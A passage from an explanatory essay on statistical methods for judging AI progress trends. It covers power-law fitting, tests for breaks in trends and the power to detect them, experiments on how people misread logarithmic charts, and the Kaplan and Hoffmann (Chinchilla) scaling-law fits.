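Another reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), used a method from the physics of phase transitions to test whether networks' limited size explains their departures from a power law. It compared networks with smaller versions made by picking nodes at random, and checked whether the departures changed with size as expected. Many networks passed, which supports the view that the underlying pattern is scale-free.

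Holme thinks that one camp is describing what a network would look like if it kept growing forever by the same mechanism, while the other is describing the finite network that exists. That seems right, but the first idea is less useful for forecasting, because forecasters can't use a power law that may begin only beyond the largest observation to decide where to extend the line.

Stumpf and Porter (2012, quoted by Holme) argued that it matters far more whether a distribution has a heavy tail, with many very large values, than whether a power law fits it. Shalizi (2007), in *So You Think You Have a Power Law*, gave similar advice but made an exception for claims that depend on how common the very largest values are, as extrapolations do.

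### Correlated data and false rejections

The standard tests also assume that the observations are independent. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, simulated sequences of 100,000 numbers that followed a power law exactly in the long run but in which each number depended on the one before. The standard test rejected the power law almost every time. Values stayed correlated for about 407 steps, so the 100,000 numbers contained only about as much information as 245 independent ones. They therefore scattered more around the power law than 100,000 independent numbers would, and the test counted the extra scatter as evidence against the law.

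Their remedy is to shuffle the data and keep only as many values as there are effectively independent observations. In the simulation, this reduced false rejections to the intended 5%. They then tested four real datasets, each against the law researchers had proposed for it, which was not always a power law. Tests on the full data rejected all four laws. After thinning, the tests no longer rejected three of them: those for earthquake magnitudes, for the gaps between uses of "the" in *Moby Dick* and, less certainly, for word frequencies in *Ulysses*. They still rejected the power law for Internet connections.

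Failure to reject the power law after such drastic thinning is weak support for it. The thinning reduces the 59,555 earthquakes to about 75 effective observations, and a test on a sample that small rarely rejects anything. The result does undermine the earlier confidence that the law was false, and the rejection for Californian earthquakes in the table of 24 datasets is open to the same doubt.

*Non-parametric power-law surrogates* (2022) uses a different method that keeps all the data. It compares the real data with simulated datasets that reproduce both the power law and the dependence between neighbouring values. For simulated sequences with short-range dependence, this brought the rejection rate back close to its intended level.

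### Scaling curves and time trends are not distributions

All these tests examine how often different values of a single quantity occur in a sample. A chart of loss against compute, or of time horizon against release date, instead shows how one quantity depends on another. If a developer trains ten models at each of six sizes, the distribution of losses depends on which sizes it chose. An α calculated from those losses would therefore reflect how the developer spread its training runs rather than how loss falls with compute. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the losses and a power-law distribution would have the same problem.

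The case against least squares does not carry over to a relation y = A x^k either. The lines that missed 2.5 so badly were fitted to histogram counts, which had empty bins and lopsided noise. For y = A x^k, the right method depends on the errors. If they are percentage errors that follow a bell curve of constant width on the logarithmic scale, a least-squares line through the logarithms is the maximum-likelihood fit. If the errors follow a bell curve of constant width on the linear scale, the maximum-likelihood fit comes from nonlinear regression, which fits the curve to the original values by least squares.

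The choice of fitting method can change the forecast a lot. For the points (1, 1), (10, 10) and (100, 200), a line fitted to the logarithms has a slope of 1.15 and gives 36,000 at x = 10,000. Nonlinear regression on the original values gives an exponent of 1.30 and a forecast of 79,000. Nonlinear regression puts nearly all the weight on the largest value, because missing 200 by 10% is a much larger absolute error than missing 1 by 50%.

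Biologists, who use power laws to relate body size to metabolism and many other traits, have argued about this for years. Critics of the logarithmic method had questioned hundreds of published results. Xiao, White and colleagues (2011) examined 471 biological power laws in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression* and found that both kinds of error occur in nature. They concluded that earlier analyses based on logarithms seemed generally valid, but recommended that researchers check the errors before choosing a method, and average the two models when the errors do not clearly favor either one. Packard (2014), a long-standing critic of the logarithmic method, reviewed the comparison again in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*.

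In AI data, the choice between nonlinear regression and fitting a line to the logarithms matters less for loss than for time horizons. Loss often changes by only a factor of a few across a chart, so the two methods weight the points fairly similarly. Time horizons that double every seven months grow about a thousandfold in six years. Nonlinear regression with equal absolute errors would fit the last few models and practically ignore the rest, while a line through the logarithms gives a 20% error in 2019 the same weight as a 20% error today. Assuming equal percentage errors is more plausible for time horizons, but the assumption still needs checking, because the early measurements may be more or less noisy than the later ones.

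Much of the rest of the procedure carries over, and the most useful part is the comparison with alternative models. An analyst can fit a loss curve with a plain power law and with a power law that has a floor, then compare the fits. The version with a floor always fits at least as well because it includes the plain version as a special case, so the comparison has to allow for that, as it does for power laws with a cut-off. A trend with a break at an unknown date is another natural alternative, though it needs its own tests.

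Scaling-law fits often have a lower cut-off too, because researchers leave out the smallest models on the grounds that the law does not apply to them yet. That may be correct, but if they choose the cut-off after looking at the chart, they have selected the stretch that looks straightest. Any simulation of the fit should then repeat that selection.

Dependence between observations is probably a worse problem for AI trends than for most of the 24 datasets. Successive models from one developer share training data, methods and staff, so a dozen releases may amount to far fewer independent observations. Gerlach and Altmann note that the problem also affects relations between variables, such as body size and other traits.

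Simulations can also test the fit of a scaling curve, but the analyst has to measure the scatter separately, for instance by repeating training runs with different random starting values. A distribution doesn't require this step because the size of an independent sample determines how much its histogram should scatter around the true curve. In the earlier example of a loss curve with a floor of 1.7, the points missed the fitted straight line by 10% to 12%. If repeated runs typically differ by 10%, a miss of that size is unremarkable, but if they differ by 1%, it rules out the line. An analyst who instead estimates the scatter from the residuals will count the misfit as noise, so a test based only on the size of the misfit will always pass the line. Only the U shape of the residuals could then reveal the error, if there are enough points to see it.

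## Statistical tests for a bend in a trend

Chance alone can produce U-shaped residuals, especially in a series of a dozen points. A break test compares how well the data fit a single straight line and a line that changes slope, then calculates how often chance would produce an improvement that large.

Suppose y is the base-2 logarithm of a quantity such as time horizon, so that slopes are in doublings per year. The two models are

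y = a + bt

y = a + bt + d(t − c)₊

where (t − c)₊ is zero before the break date c and equals t − c after it. The slope is b before the break and b + d afterwards, and the two pieces meet at c. Statisticians call this segmented regression.

If the analyst fixed c before looking at the data, an ordinary test is enough. The classic one is the Chow test, which fits a separate line on each side of the date and so also lets the level jump. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the statistic as

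F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − m)]

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared residuals without and with the break, k is the number of parameters that may change, n is the number of points and m is the number of parameters in the larger model. The same formula works for joined lines, with k = 1 and m = 3. If a break in joined lines reduces the sum from 10 to 7 in a series of 20 points, F is 3/(7/17) = 7.3. If there were no break, F would be at least that large about 1.5% of the time.

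### Searching for the date

Analysts rarely know the date of a bend in advance. Menke (2023), in *More on the Acceleration of Global Warming*, points out that asking whether warming sped up in 2008 requires a different test from asking whether it sped up sometime around 2008. Trying every date and keeping the largest F statistic makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so the proper comparison is with the largest F that the same search would find in data with no bend.

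Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the distribution of that largest value in long series. In Andrews's (2003) corrected table, the 5% threshold for a change in one parameter is 3.79 for a fixed date in the middle of the series and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70%. These values are a rough guide for trends, because they assume explanatory variables whose behaviour is stable over time, and calendar time always increases.

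Robert Davies's formula suits joined lines better. Priulla and D'Angelo (2024), in *Sequential hypothesis testing for selecting the number of changepoints in segmented regression*, give it as

p ≈ Φ(−M) + V exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

M is the largest value of d divided by its standard error, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and V is the total amount this ratio rises and falls as the candidate date moves along the series. The second term corrects for searching over many dates. For a test that allows both speed-ups and slowdowns, p doubles. With evenly spaced points and a search over the middle 70%, the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.53. An analyst who searches but keeps the 1.96 threshold would find a break in up to 19% of straight trends.

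Tests on short series also need simulation. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth on about 200 quarters of data. The largest test statistic was 27, with a p-value of 0.008 by large-sample theory but 0.106 when Hansen simulated data without a break. Most AI series are far shorter. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems direct research experiments, took the same approach, rerunning its search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. One of its measures had a peak F of 7.2, well above the threshold of about 4 for a break date fixed in advance, but the p-value was 0.12 after allowing for the search.

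### Choosing between a line, a break and a curve

Another approach is to fit both models and choose the one with the lower Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n ln(σ²) + p ln(n)

Here σ² is the variance of the residuals and p is the number of parameters. A joined break adds two parameters, its date and its change of slope, so it lowers BIC only if it reduces the first term by more than 2 ln(n). Priulla and D'Angelo generated 500 straight-line series of 100 points each. BIC falsely detected at least one break in 3.4% of them, the Davies test in 1.8%, and the older Akaike criterion, whose penalty is only 2 per parameter, in 40%. BIC's low rate doesn't hold for short series, because the penalty for a break is 9.2 at 100 points but only 5.0 at 12.

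The methods can also give different results on real data. For land temperatures since 1850, both criteria gave three breaks, while the sequence of tests that Priulla and D'Angelo propose found only one, in 1979.

A trend with a break may fit better only because it is compared with a straight line. The growth rate could instead have risen steadily, which gives a parabola, y = a + bt + et², on a semi-log plot. When a break falls in the middle of an evenly spaced series, the best-fitting parabola accounts for 94% of the broken line's squared departure from the best-fitting straight line. To tell the break from a parabola as reliably as from a straight line, the data therefore need a quarter of the scatter or 16 times as many points.

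If a quantity doubles every seven months for two years and then every four months for two years, the best-fitting parabola on a log scale stays within 0.24 doublings of it throughout. Two years after the data end, the parabola is 2.5 doublings (a factor of 5.6) above the continued four-month trend, because its growth rate keeps rising. A significant result from a break test is little help in choosing between these forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single break in its own model. METR had fitted a straight line to its time horizons with an R-squared of 0.98, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a different curve for them.

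### How long a real acceleration takes to detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change that really happened. If time horizons double every seven months for five years and then every four months, the rate rises by 1.29 doublings a year, from 1.71 to 3.00. A typical model is then 0.64 doublings above the old trend six months after the break and 1.9 doublings above it after eighteen months. If individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings (a factor of 1.6), the first gap is less than one standard deviation and the second is nearly three.

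A test uses all the models together. The table assumes one model every three months, independent errors of known size and a 5% significance level. The last column uses the threshold of 2.53, which applies to a search for the bend over the middle 70% of the series.

| Months since the break | Gap from old trend (doublings) | Standard error of the slope change (doublings a year) | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date searched for |
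|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.48 | 14% | Outside the search |
| 12 | 1.29 | 0.69 | 47% | 26% |
| 18 | 1.93 | 0.44 | 83% | 65% |
| 24 | 2.57 | 0.33 | 97% | 92% |

The search cannot find the break when it is only six months old, because the search leaves out the last 15% of the series, where estimates are unreliable. Hansen notes that these tests have little power near the end of a series, which is the critical period for forecasting. If the break's date is known, a test at six months can detect it, but only if the estimated speed-up is at least 2.9 doublings a year, which is more than twice the true speed-up.

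If the scatter were smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.35 doublings, the chance of detecting a bend with a known date after twelve months would be 96% instead of 47%.

### What is different about AI data

The table is too optimistic for AI data because real series break several of its assumptions. Some series have very few points. *TasteVal* required only three models on each side of a candidate break, and fitting a line to three points leaves only one spare observation for measuring scatter. For the measure on which it found a significant break, the search picked the same date in only 48% of resampled datasets.

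Many AI trends also include only models that set a record when they came out, so models with lucky scores are more likely to enter the series than models with unlucky ones. If a score is 1.4 doublings too high on a trend that doubles every seven months, typical models take about ten months to match it. This leaves a gap in the series and distorts the slope on both sides.

Records also depend on how many models compete. With a normal distribution, the best of five models is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. If the standard deviation is 0.7 doublings, increasing the number of models tested each year from five to 50 would raise the yearly record by an extra 0.76 doublings on average, even if the typical model improved no faster than before. Resampling the residuals of the record-setters does not correct for this. A better check is to simulate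 every model on an unbroken trend, keep only the record-setters and run the break test on those.

Measurement errors can affect many models at once. METR estimates all its time horizons from the same 228 software tasks and the human times assigned to them, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes. If the human times for tasks longer than four hours were double their true values, horizons would rise by up to one extra doubling as models moved into that range. Testing more models would not average out this error, and a break test could show a bend even if progress had not sped up.

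Errors that persist from one observation to the next have a similar effect. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested four temperature records for changes in the rate of warming. When they assumed independent errors, they found several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. But the residuals were strongly correlated, so that model was invalid. When the researchers allowed for the correlation, they found no change after the early 1970s.

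Many people test for a break because the chart already seems to bend. Adjusting for the search over break dates only partly corrects for this, since the analyst may also have chosen the benchmark, the starting date or the group of models after seeing the results. Beaulieu and colleagues object even to testing only for an increase if the analyst chose that direction after seeing the same data, because doing so overstates the significance. The cleanest remedy is to state the break date and the expected new slope, then test them on models released later.

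### Two studies of detection limits

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale and used simulated data to test how quickly they could detect an acceleration. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and capability suddenly starts rising twice as fast in 2027, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation drops scores below 5% or above 95%. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, fitted a line with one break to the leading models and declared an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

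With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detectable within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had much less effect on detection time.

Detection is this fast partly because the simulated data are plentiful and have little scatter. The example has 60 models a year, compared with four in the table above, and their scatter equals only one or two months of progress. By comparison, a scatter of 0.7 doublings equals five months of progress when the doubling time is seven months. The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the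 method caught all of them, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives the detection time but not the false-alarm rate.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for a much simpler problem. In its model, progress comes from separate ideas that arrive at random, and each idea multiplies capability by the same factor. The average arrival rate is constant under steady progress, whereas under acceleration every idea raises the logarithm of the rate by a fixed amount ℓ, so capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The observer sees every idea, knows both the starting rate and ℓ, and decides once which of the two processes is at work.

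After k ideas the two log rates differ by kℓ, and the next waiting time adds evidence in proportion to (kℓ)². The total after n ideas is therefore roughly proportional to ℓ²n³. For small ℓ, keeping both kinds of error to 5% requires about

n = 3.19 ℓ^(−2/3)

Halving ℓ therefore requires only 59% more ideas. Li and colleagues also calculated exact values for a process in which capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months.

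| Gain in capability per idea | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left until capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can decide with most of the time still left if progress comes in small steps, but with almost none left if it comes in a few large ones. No other analysis of the same record of ideas could do better, but real observers are worse off because they see model releases rather than ideas. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that not knowing the starting rate would require about 1.59 times as many ideas. Their result also assumes that the acceleration starts at the beginning of the record, so it leaves out the added difficulty of searching for a break date.

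### When a test finds no break

The temperature study shows how large a change a test can miss. In one record, the best candidate for a recent break was 2012, with warming of 0.019°C a year before it and 0.029°C a year after. That is a 53% increase, but the later rate would have had to reach at least 0.039°C a year to be detected. For a change in 2010, the smallest detectable increase was 84% with data up to 2024 and would fall to 39% with data up to 2040. Beaulieu and colleagues concluded that the record was too short, and did not rule out an acceleration.

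The more power a test has, the more a negative result counts against an acceleration. In the time-horizon example with a known date, a test after six months finds no acceleration 86% of the time if growth has sped up and 95% of the time if it hasn't. A negative result is therefore only 1.1 times as likely without a speed-up as with one, which makes it very weak evidence against a speed-up. After 24 months, the ratio is about 37.

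The margin of error on the slope shows the same difference. If the estimated change is exactly zero, the 95% interval after six months includes both a doubling time of 2.6 months and a complete halt in progress. After 24 months, the interval covers doubling times from 5.1 to 11.2 months, which excludes the four-month trend.

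## Experiments on how people read log charts

Most people who look at a chart judge by eye whether the points lie on a line, how steep it is and where it leads, without running a break test. Psychologists and statisticians have tested how well people do this on logarithmic axes, mostly with charts of Covid cases or invented exponential data, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments log axes confused more than half of the readers, while in others they reduced a well-known error. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments tested different skills, such as reading a value, comparing growth rates, spotting a curve or extending a trend. A log axis makes some of these harder and others easier.

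### Reading values and increases

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents the country's total Covid deaths up to April 18, 2020. About half saw a linear chart and the rest saw a semi-log chart. When asked whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12, 84% of the linear-chart group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the semi-log group. The gap was wider for a similar question about an invented disease. From their regression, an estimated 92% of the linear-chart group and 10% of the semi-log group answered that one correctly.

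People guessing between the two weeks would be right half the time, so many of the log readers must have made the same mistake. More people died in the later week, but deaths multiplied by a larger factor in the earlier one, so the log curve rises more in the earlier week. Anyone who reads that rise as a number of deaths will pick the wrong week. Participants made this mistake even though each chart came with a short explanation of its scale, and they were as confident as those who saw the linear chart.

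The question favours linear charts because it asks for a difference in deaths, not a percentage. In replies to readers of their blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the researchers accepted that people might do better on a log chart with other questions or a better-drawn axis. One reader had pointed out that the chart's axis had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000.

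Romano and colleagues also reported that the scale affected people's policy preferences, but the evidence is weaker. In a simple comparison, none of the policy answers differed significantly between the two groups. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including those to the comprehension questions, which the scale had affected. A Canadian study they cite found that the scale had no effect on respondents.

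*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results on comprehension from 95 Lithuanian students, about half in foreign languages and half in computer science. The students saw invented daily case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a log axis. One point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the log axis, so its value was about 300, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.16. In the log group, 42% chose 300, compared with 86% of the linear group. The usual mistake was to answer 500, which is roughly halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a linear axis. Asked which of two one-day rises in Spain was larger, 95% of the linear group and 42% of the log group answered correctly. Another 52% of the log group treated equal distances on the axis as equal numbers of cases.

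Scientists misread log charts too. Menge and colleagues (2018) surveyed ecologists and found that they interpreted graphs more accurately with linear axes than with logarithmic ones. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) reports that a common misconception in that survey was that a straight line on a log-log plot shows a linear relation. For example, y = x² appears as a straight line on a log-log plot. If the line runs from (10, 100) to (1,000, 1,000,000), a reader with this misconception would expect y to be about 500,000 at the midpoint, x = 505, when it is actually about 255,000.

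Axis labels also influence the values people read from a chart. *Pandemics, Graphics, and Perception of Log Scales* (Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas, 2022) describes an experiment on invented populations of Ewoks and Tribbles, in which people based their estimates on the nearest data point and on the gridlines. Robinson (2022) concluded in *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale* that this anchoring, together with rounding, made estimates of large values on the log scale less accurate. Rounding to the nearest mark causes larger absolute errors at the top of a log axis, where the newest AI systems usually appear.

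### Comparing growth rates

Growth rates should be easier to compare on a semi-log plot, where they appear as slopes. The answers to one of the Lithuanian questions support this. The Czech outbreak followed the same course as Spain's large outbreak but started later. Finland's outbreak was small. When asked which of these two countries the Czech Republic would come to resemble, 96% of the log group correctly chose Spain, compared with 60% of the linear group. On the linear chart, the early Czech cases looked more like Finland's.

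Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found no such advantage. They asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their Covid cases would double, a direct question about growth rates. The scale made no significant difference to the accuracy of the rankings. Many participants may not have known that slope on a log chart represents percentage growth. In another of their experiments, only 43% of 265 people could identify the main feature of a log chart, even after an explanation of both kinds of chart.

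The log scale did make growth seem slower. The same 265 people rated the growth of cases in several countries on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 5.3 for linear charts and 4.5 for log charts of the same data. If this carries over to AI, the same trend will seem slower to people on a log chart, even when they can rank trends equally well on either scale.

### Picking the odd chart out of a line-up

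Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas tested which curves people can tell apart using a statistical line-up, named after the police procedure. The participant sees 20 small charts and picks the one that looks most different. Nineteen show random datasets generated from the same curve, and one shows data from another curve. A participant who guessed would be right 5% of the time. The charts have no axis labels, so the task requires no understanding of logarithms.

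All the curves rose from 10 to roughly 100, so people could not use the endpoints as a clue. Halfway across, the most curved had reached about 18, the medium one 28 and the least curved 41. A straight line between the endpoints would pass through 55 on a linear axis and 32 on a logarithmic one. The medium curve is therefore nearly straight on the log chart, while the most curved bends upward and the least curved bends downward. A pure exponential would be straight on a log chart, but each of these curves is an exponential plus a constant.

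311 people judged 3,958 line-ups and found the odd chart in 65% of those on the log scale and 47% of those on the linear scale. The log scale's advantage depended on which curves they had to tell apart.

| Odd chart | Other 19 charts | Scale on which people did better |
|---|---|---|
| Most curved | Least curved | No difference |
| Most curved | Medium | Log |
| Medium | Most curved | Log |
| Least curved | Most curved | Log |
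| Least curved | Medium | Log |
| Medium | Least curved | Linear |

On the linear scale, people mostly missed charts that were less curved than the others. Their accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 91.6% across the six combinations, so at worst they did no better than chance. On the log scale, accuracy ranged from 46.6% to 89%.

Robinson and colleagues explain the pattern with an earlier finding that people spot a curve among straight lines more easily than a straight line among curves. The last row of the table fits this well. The medium curve stands out against 19 nearly straight ones on a linear chart, whereas on a log chart it is nearly straight and the other 19 bend.

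This is mildly encouraging for semi-log plots of AI progress, because a person who expects steady exponential growth and checks for an acceleration is looking for a curve where there should be a line, which is easier than the reverse. But each chart in the experiment had 50 points and covered only one order of magnitude. AI trends often have fewer points and cover several orders of magnitude, so a given deviation takes up less height on the chart. The experiment also used smooth curves rather than lines with a break, and participants could compare 20 charts side by side. Someone looking at a single AI trend can compare it only with an imagined or fitted line.

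### Extending an exponential trend

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error known as exponential-growth bias. Suppose a quantity has gone from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. After four more doublings it will be 1,280, but someone who keeps adding the last increase, 40, will expect 240. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria documented the bias in 1975, both when people saw the data in tables and when they saw it in graphs. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that showing people more data points did not improve their forecasts.

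A log axis should help people extrapolate exponential growth, because they only have to continue a straight line. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues review two studies that support this. Hutzler and colleagues (2021) found that people made more accurate estimates from epidemic curves on a log scale. Changing the range of the vertical axis also shifted people's predictions on linear charts but not on log charts. Ciccione and colleagues (2022) found that a log scale could reduce people's underestimation of exponential growth. Accuracy also depended on how noisy the data were and on whether people pointed to a position on the chart or named a number.

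Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas showed about 300 participants charts whose points stopped halfway or three quarters of the way across, and had them use a mouse to draw a trend through the points and on to the right-hand edge. The data grew by either 11% or 26% per unit of time. At the faster rate, people drew the continuation clearly too low on the linear scale. They did better on the log scale, though Robinson and colleagues still saw some underestimation. At the slower rate, the scale made little difference.

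The results are less favourable to log charts when people have to give a number. Romano and colleagues asked people to forecast total US deaths one week ahead, when the count stood at 39,014. The average forecast was 71,250 in the log group and 63,429 in the linear group, and the actual figure was 54,256. The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of a standard statistical model. Their regression implies that 30% of forecasts in the log group and 41% in the linear group were accurate.

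However, those deaths were no longer growing exponentially. The curve on the log chart was already flattening, so anyone who continued its earlier slope would predict too many deaths. The statistical model used as a yardstick, ARIMA(0,2,1), also extends the recent trend as a straight line on a linear axis. The test therefore suited the linear chart, and it gives little evidence about how well people extend growth that really is exponential.

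Ryan and Evers tested forecasts of exponential growth by showing 403 people the first 25 days of an invented epidemic that followed an exact exponential. Forecasts for one to ten days ahead were off by about 900 more cases on average when people saw the log chart. Their experiment with 266 people and real data also found larger errors on the log scale. But neither difference was significant in the analysis they had committed to in advance. They switched to another analysis because the planned one barely reduced the influence of extreme answers and did not make full use of each person's repeated forecasts. Their reasons are sensible, but a result that depends on switching analyses is weak evidence that log charts make forecasts worse.

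In both experiments, more than 70% of all forecasts were too low. The log scale made overestimates more common in the experiment with real data but less common in the one with the invented epidemic, so it did not reliably correct or reverse exponential-growth bias.

The Lithuanian students were asked for the number of Czech cases on day 10, and the correct answer was 640. The linear group answered about 350 on average. The log group's average was about 750 higher, or roughly 1,100, based on the regression estimate. As ratios, the two errors are similar, since the linear group's average was too low by a factor of 1.8 and the log group's was too high by a factor of 1.7. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues conclude that log charts are better for prediction, but their strongest evidence comes from the question about which country the Czech Republic would resemble, which didn't require a number.

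The difference probably arises because naming a number takes two steps. The reader first extends the line, which is easier on a log chart, and then converts its height into a value, which is harder. On an axis with 2 cm per order of magnitude, placing the end of the line 3 mm too high raises the forecast by 41%. Readers of AI charts can avoid the second step by calculating the value from the doubling time instead of reading it off the axis.

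### Fitting a straight line by eye

To extend a noisy trend, a person first has to fit a line to it. Mosteller and colleagues (1981) had 153 graduate students and postdocs fit lines by eye to four scatterplots, using a transparent sheet with a line on it. The slopes they chose tended to follow the principal axis of the points instead of the least-squares line. Least squares minimizes the vertical distances from the points to the line, while the principal axis minimizes the perpendicular distances, which makes it steeper when the points are noisy.

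Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022), in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, repeated the test with lines drawn by mouse. Thirty-five people, many recruited from online groups interested in data visualization, completed 131 plots of 30 points each. Their lines also followed the principal axis, most clearly when the data were noisy. Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) found that people overstated rising and falling slopes, and that the error grew with noise and the number of points.

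In the noisiest of the four datasets, the true slope was −0.70 and the principal axis would have a slope of about −0.80, or 14% steeper. A similar error on a semi-log plot would make a seven-month doubling time look like 6.2 months, and 11-fold growth over two years look like 15-fold. The error is much smaller when the points lie close to the line. METR's original time-horizon trend had an R-squared of 0.98, and at that value the principal axis is only about 1% too steep if the line rises at 45 degrees on the page. Fitting by eye is therefore riskier for scattered benchmark scores, especially for the few points after a suspected break.

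### Experts and training

None of these experiments tested AI researchers or professional forecasters, and none used charts of AI progress. The closest evidence on experts is the survey of ecologists, which suggests that scientific training does not prevent people from misreading log axes. Before any instruction, the computer science students in Lithuania did no better than the language students, though they were more confident. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested 132 people on charts that span large ranges of values and found little or no correlation between their familiarity with log scales and their performance.

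Skill with numbers may matter more than familiarity. In Ryan and Evers's experiment with the invented epidemic, each additional correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with a forecast error about 1,600 cases smaller. Ciccione and colleagues also found that people with more mathematical knowledge underestimated less. AI researchers would probably score well on both measures, so they may make smaller errors than the general public, but this is a guess.

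These experiments also didn't test several of the judgments that matter most for AI, such as finding a break in a noisy semi-log series of a dozen points or extending a trend several years ahead. Robinson and colleagues did ask participants to estimate doubling times, the figure that people most often take from METR's chart, but in 2022 they described those answers as messy and said they had barely begun to analyse them.

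Short training helps, at least immediately afterward. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed the log group two slides explaining that each main label was ten times the previous one and that the smaller marks were unevenly spaced. Correct readings of the value halfway between 100 and 1,000 then rose from 35% to 89% among the science students, but only from 50% to 58% among the humanities students. The linear group saw slides explaining that outbreaks can differ in size and timing. The science students' average forecast rose from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, and the humanities students' average rose from 282 to 406.

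The slides may not have caused all of the improvement. The students were answering the same questions about the same data a second time, and the new charts had more labels and gridlines. No group got the new charts without the slides, or answered twice with the original charts and no slides. Better labelling could account for much of the improvement, and it would be easier than training every reader.

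Ryan and Evers did use a control group. Some of their 739 participants watched a video about log scales that lasted under two minutes, and the others watched a painter describe how to paint a nature scene. The explanation reduced but did not eliminate the tendency to judge growth as slower on a log chart. Both studies tested people right after the training, so they do not show whether the benefit lasts.

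## Fitted curves of language-model loss against scale

To predict the loss of a large training run, AI developers train many smaller models and fit an equation to their losses. Since developers choose the size, data and settings of every model, their evidence should be much better than a trend across released models. But two leading labs fitted contradictory lines to the results of similar experiments, and curves that fit the same runs almost equally well can give very different predictions for larger ones.

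### The standard equation

The most widely used equation comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data.

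Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens uses compute C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, a 1% larger model must train on about 1% less data. The larger size cuts the size term, A/N^a, by about a%, and the lost data raises the data term, B/D^b, by about b%. The best split between size and data is where these changes cancel, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Together with C = 6ND, this means the best model size grows as C^(b/(a + b)).

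Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, used Hoffmann's procedure to fit the five constants. For any trial values, a program compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It squares differences below about 0.1% and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few failed runs don't dominate. It then adjusts the constants until no small change reduces the total misfit. Where it ends up can depend on where it starts, so it starts from 4,500 combinations and keeps the best result. For Hoffmann's data, this gave

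L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two shrinking terms are about 0.08 each and the total loss is 1.97, so the floor makes up 92% of the loss. Ten times more compute, split evenly between model size and data, would remove a third of the loss above the floor but lower the total loss by only 2.7%.

### Two straight lines with different slopes

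In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published a different rule for splitting compute between model size and data. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both trained many models, estimated the best model size at each compute budget and fitted a straight line on a log-log plot. Kaplan's line had a slope of 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size (the amount of data a model processes between updates). Hoffmann's had a slope of about 0.5. With ten times as much compute, a slope of 0.73 means training a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data, while a slope of 0.5 means increasing both by a factor of 3.2.

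Developers used Kaplan's rule to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team tested its own rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. At Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan's uncorrected line gives a best size of 3.8 trillion parameters, 54 times the size given by Hoffmann's rule.

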